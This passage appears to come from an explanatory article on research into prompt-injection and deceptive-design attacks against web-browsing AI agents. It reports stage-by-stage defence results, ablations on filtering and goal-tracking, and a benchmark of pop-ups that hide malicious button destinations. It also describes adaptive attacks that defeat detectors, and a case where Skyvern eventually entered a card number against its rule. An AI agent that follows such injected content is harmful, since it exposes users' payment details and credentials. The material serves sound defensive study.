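The table combines injection with deceptive page design. Each percentage is a share of the attacks that had got past the earlier stages.

| Harness | Stopped while reading | Stopped while planning | Stopped while acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 10% | 35% | 2% |
| Browser Use, with screenshots | 10% | 47% | 0% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 12% | 51% | 4% |
| Browser Use, text only | 19% | 44% | 0% |
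| Agent-E | 79% | 11% | 0% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 15% | 78% | 0% |

Out of 100 attacks on Agent-E, about 79 stopped while it was reading the page and only about two more during planning, so around 19 succeeded. The main results give somewhat higher success rates for Agent-E, 25% for injection and 23% for deceptive design. For the text-only version of Browser Use, the stage figures imply 45%, but the main results give 35% and 37%. The paper doesn't explain these differences, so the stage figures are more useful for broad comparisons than for exact ones.

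Agent-E did well at the reading stage because it extracts only the text and elements relevant to the task. This reduces the chance of hidden text reaching the model and can make suspicious content easier to notice. In one run, Agent-E warned that a product survey had no legitimate reason to ask for a credit-card number. The four harnesses that used screenshots stopped 15% of attacks or fewer at this stage. The text-only version of Browser Use stopped only 19%, so leaving out screenshots wasn't enough.

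Skyvern 1.0 stopped most attacks during planning, when it repeatedly compared the next step with the user's request. Agent-E was weak at this stage because it passes information between several model roles. One role could summarise a malicious instruction as part of a plan, and the next could accept it as a legitimate order because it no longer looked like text from an untrusted page.

Attacks that reached the last stage nearly always succeeded. An individual click or form entry looks ordinary, whatever led the agent to make it. Wu and colleagues found no successful defence at this stage in harnesses that used fixed rules to carry out actions.

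At the planning stage, the researchers also counted cases in which the agent overlooked the attack and carried on with the user's task. Overlooking the attack kept the user safe in the test, but an agent that overlooks one malicious instruction may notice and follow a clearer one.

An agent can also reverse a decision when it repeats a task. In a deceptive-design test, a user asked Skyvern 1.0 to complete a job application that asked for a card number near the end. Skyvern had derived a rule against providing sensitive information from the user's request, and at first it refused to fill in the field. It submitted the form successfully but didn't notice, so it kept trying. In later attempts, it dismissed the field as irrelevant, then decided that it was necessary, and finally entered the number, even though the rule was in its prompt every time.

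### Filtering the page and showing the planner the user's goal

The researchers tested some of these explanations by changing one part of a harness at a time. They ran GPT-4o on a sample of 100 tasks that again combined injection and deceptive design.

In the first experiment, Wu and colleagues removed Agent-E's filter and gave the model every element on the page. The share of attacks that stopped at the reading stage fell from 56.94% to 50.70%. They attribute the fall to the extra content making suspicious parts of the page harder for the model to pick out.

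This is weak evidence for filtering. The percentages correspond to 41 of 72 attacks with the filter and 36 of 71 without it, and chance could easily produce a difference of five attacks. Even without its filter, Agent-E stopped about half the attacks at this stage, so the filter explains only a small part of its advantage over the other harnesses.

Filtering also can't solve the problem found on the pages without injected text. A harness can remove a hidden instruction to enter a card number, but it will usually keep a visible card field, because many users do want to pay for something. Deciding whether the field belongs in the current task requires knowing the user's goal.

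Agent-E's planner originally received only the output of an earlier role. In the second experiment, the researchers also showed it the user's original request, so it could compare each planned action with what the user had asked for. The share of remaining attacks that stopped at the planning stage rose from 19.35% to 43.59%.

These percentages match the planner stopping 6 of 31 attacks before the change and 17 of 39 after it, a difference that chance would seldom produce. However, more attacks reached the planner in the second run, so on these counts 25 got past it before the change and 22 after. The total number of successful attacks therefore probably fell much less than the rise in the share stopped by the planner suggests.

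A third experiment supports the same explanation. When the researchers removed the instruction that told Skyvern 1.0's planner to keep to the user's goal, the share of attacks that stopped at the planner fell from 70.73% to 54.05%. Showing a planner the original request takes little extra work and, unlike a filter, doesn't remove anything from the page. But the model still has to compare the page with that request correctly, which Skyvern 1.0 eventually failed to do in the job application.

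The paper's reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted that the evidence for filtering and for keeping the goal in view came from experiments. They objected that the conclusions about screenshots versus text and one planner versus several came only from comparing harnesses that also differed in other ways. They also warned that a fixed set of attacks soon becomes outdated.

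### Pop-ups that conceal where their buttons lead

An agent that works only from screenshots avoids most hidden instructions, but it can't see where a button leads. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues examined this weakness in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026). Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, uses pop-ups that look like ordinary security checks, sign-in requests or permission requests. The visible text doesn't mention the attacker's aim, and the button's destination appears only in the HTML.

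These attacks combine a visible message with a hidden address. Unlike in most structural injections, the hidden part contains no instruction. Comparing the code with the screen to find hidden text would not expose these attacks, because nearly every link on the web has an address in the code that isn't fully visible on the page.

The researchers tested two agents on 180 pages each, combining six pop-ups, ten websites and three malicious outcomes. Clicking the pop-up's button either started a download at once, opened a false sign-in page or opened a page that asked for a permission. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One received only screenshots, while the other also received a numbered list of the page's buttons and fields, with their roles and labels. As the researchers describe it, the list didn't include the buttons' destinations, so building the model's input from page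 code doesn't guarantee that the model will see where a button leads.

Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 92.0% of 540 runs with the screenshot-only agent and 89.3% with the other. Zhang and colleagues then tested defences against the original pages and against versions that an attacker had adapted to each defence. The table gives the attack success rates for some of these defences.

| Defence | Screenshots only, original pages | Screenshots only, adapted pages | Screenshots and list, original pages | Screenshots and list, adapted pages |
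|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Warning from WASP | 97.2% | 98.7% | 93.7% | 97.4% |

WARD, a detector designed to use the page's HTML as well as a screenshot, stopped almost none of the attacks. The attacker's sites were placeholders on a local machine, so their addresses may have given WARD fewer clues than a real phishing site's would. SnapGuard did well on the original pages, mostly by responding to their plain appearance rather than recognising the deception. DeAction checks whether each planned action fits the user's task. In-Context Defense shows the agent examples of safe reasoning, which helped the screenshot-only agent but not the other agent.

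Averaged across all the defences tested, adapted attacks succeeded in 91.87% of runs with the screenshot-only agent and 91.99% with the other agent. The researchers limited the number of attempts to adapt each page, so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

Several defences worked much better when the pop-up openly described the attacker's task. On pages from VPI-Bench, an earlier benchmark, these attacks succeeded in 35.1% of runs with the agent that received a list. WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced that to zero. A defence can therefore do very well in a test with explicit instructions and still miss an ordinary-looking request with a malicious destination.

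The adapted pages also worked on two other open models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The researchers tested only pages that had fooled the Qwen agent in at least two of three runs. Average success rates ranged from 84% to 95%, depending on the model and the type of agent. AdvAgent's hidden texts had succeeded on a second model only 18% of the time. Ordinary sign-in requests may transfer better because they don't rely on one model's reaction to unusual wording, although selecting pages that had already worked also raised the new rates.

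Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD on the attack pages to improve it. The retrained version stopped every original attack, but it also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups in the screenshot-only test and 76.7% in the other test, up from 1.1% in both. Such a detector would often interrupt people who were trying to sign in or choose their notification settings. Even without retraining, DeAction raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with the agent that received a list.

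The test pages probably made the attacks easier. The website behind each pop-up was only a picture, and the pop-up had a single button, so the agent had little else to click. The study also counted any text typed into the fake sign-in page as a successful attack, even if it wasn't a real password. These rates show how readily two agents on a small model followed a pop-up, not how often agents would give away passwords on working sites.

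Detectors also performed worse when they read screenshots instead of the accessibility tree. In BrowseSafe++, the benchmark built from injections on real pages, Chen and colleagues scored detectors by combining the share of attacks they catch with the share of their warnings that are correct. GPT-5.4 nano scored 78 out of 100 with the accessibility tree but only 38 with screenshots, although every injection was visible in both. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite dropped only from 83 to 79, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the model.

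Checking a web page in several formats can help when different formats reveal different attacks. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of the injections in BrowseSafe++ with its best single text format, and 88% when a warning in any of three formats counted. Accepting a warning from any format also gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

When a button hides its destination, a harness could check the address after the agent clicks and before the browser opens it. This check wouldn't depend on what the pop-up says or how the model responds to it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a strict limit on which sites the agent could open. Such a limit would stop a button from leading to an unknown site, but it would also have to allow legitimate sign-in pages, which often belong to a different company from the one whose site the user is visiting.
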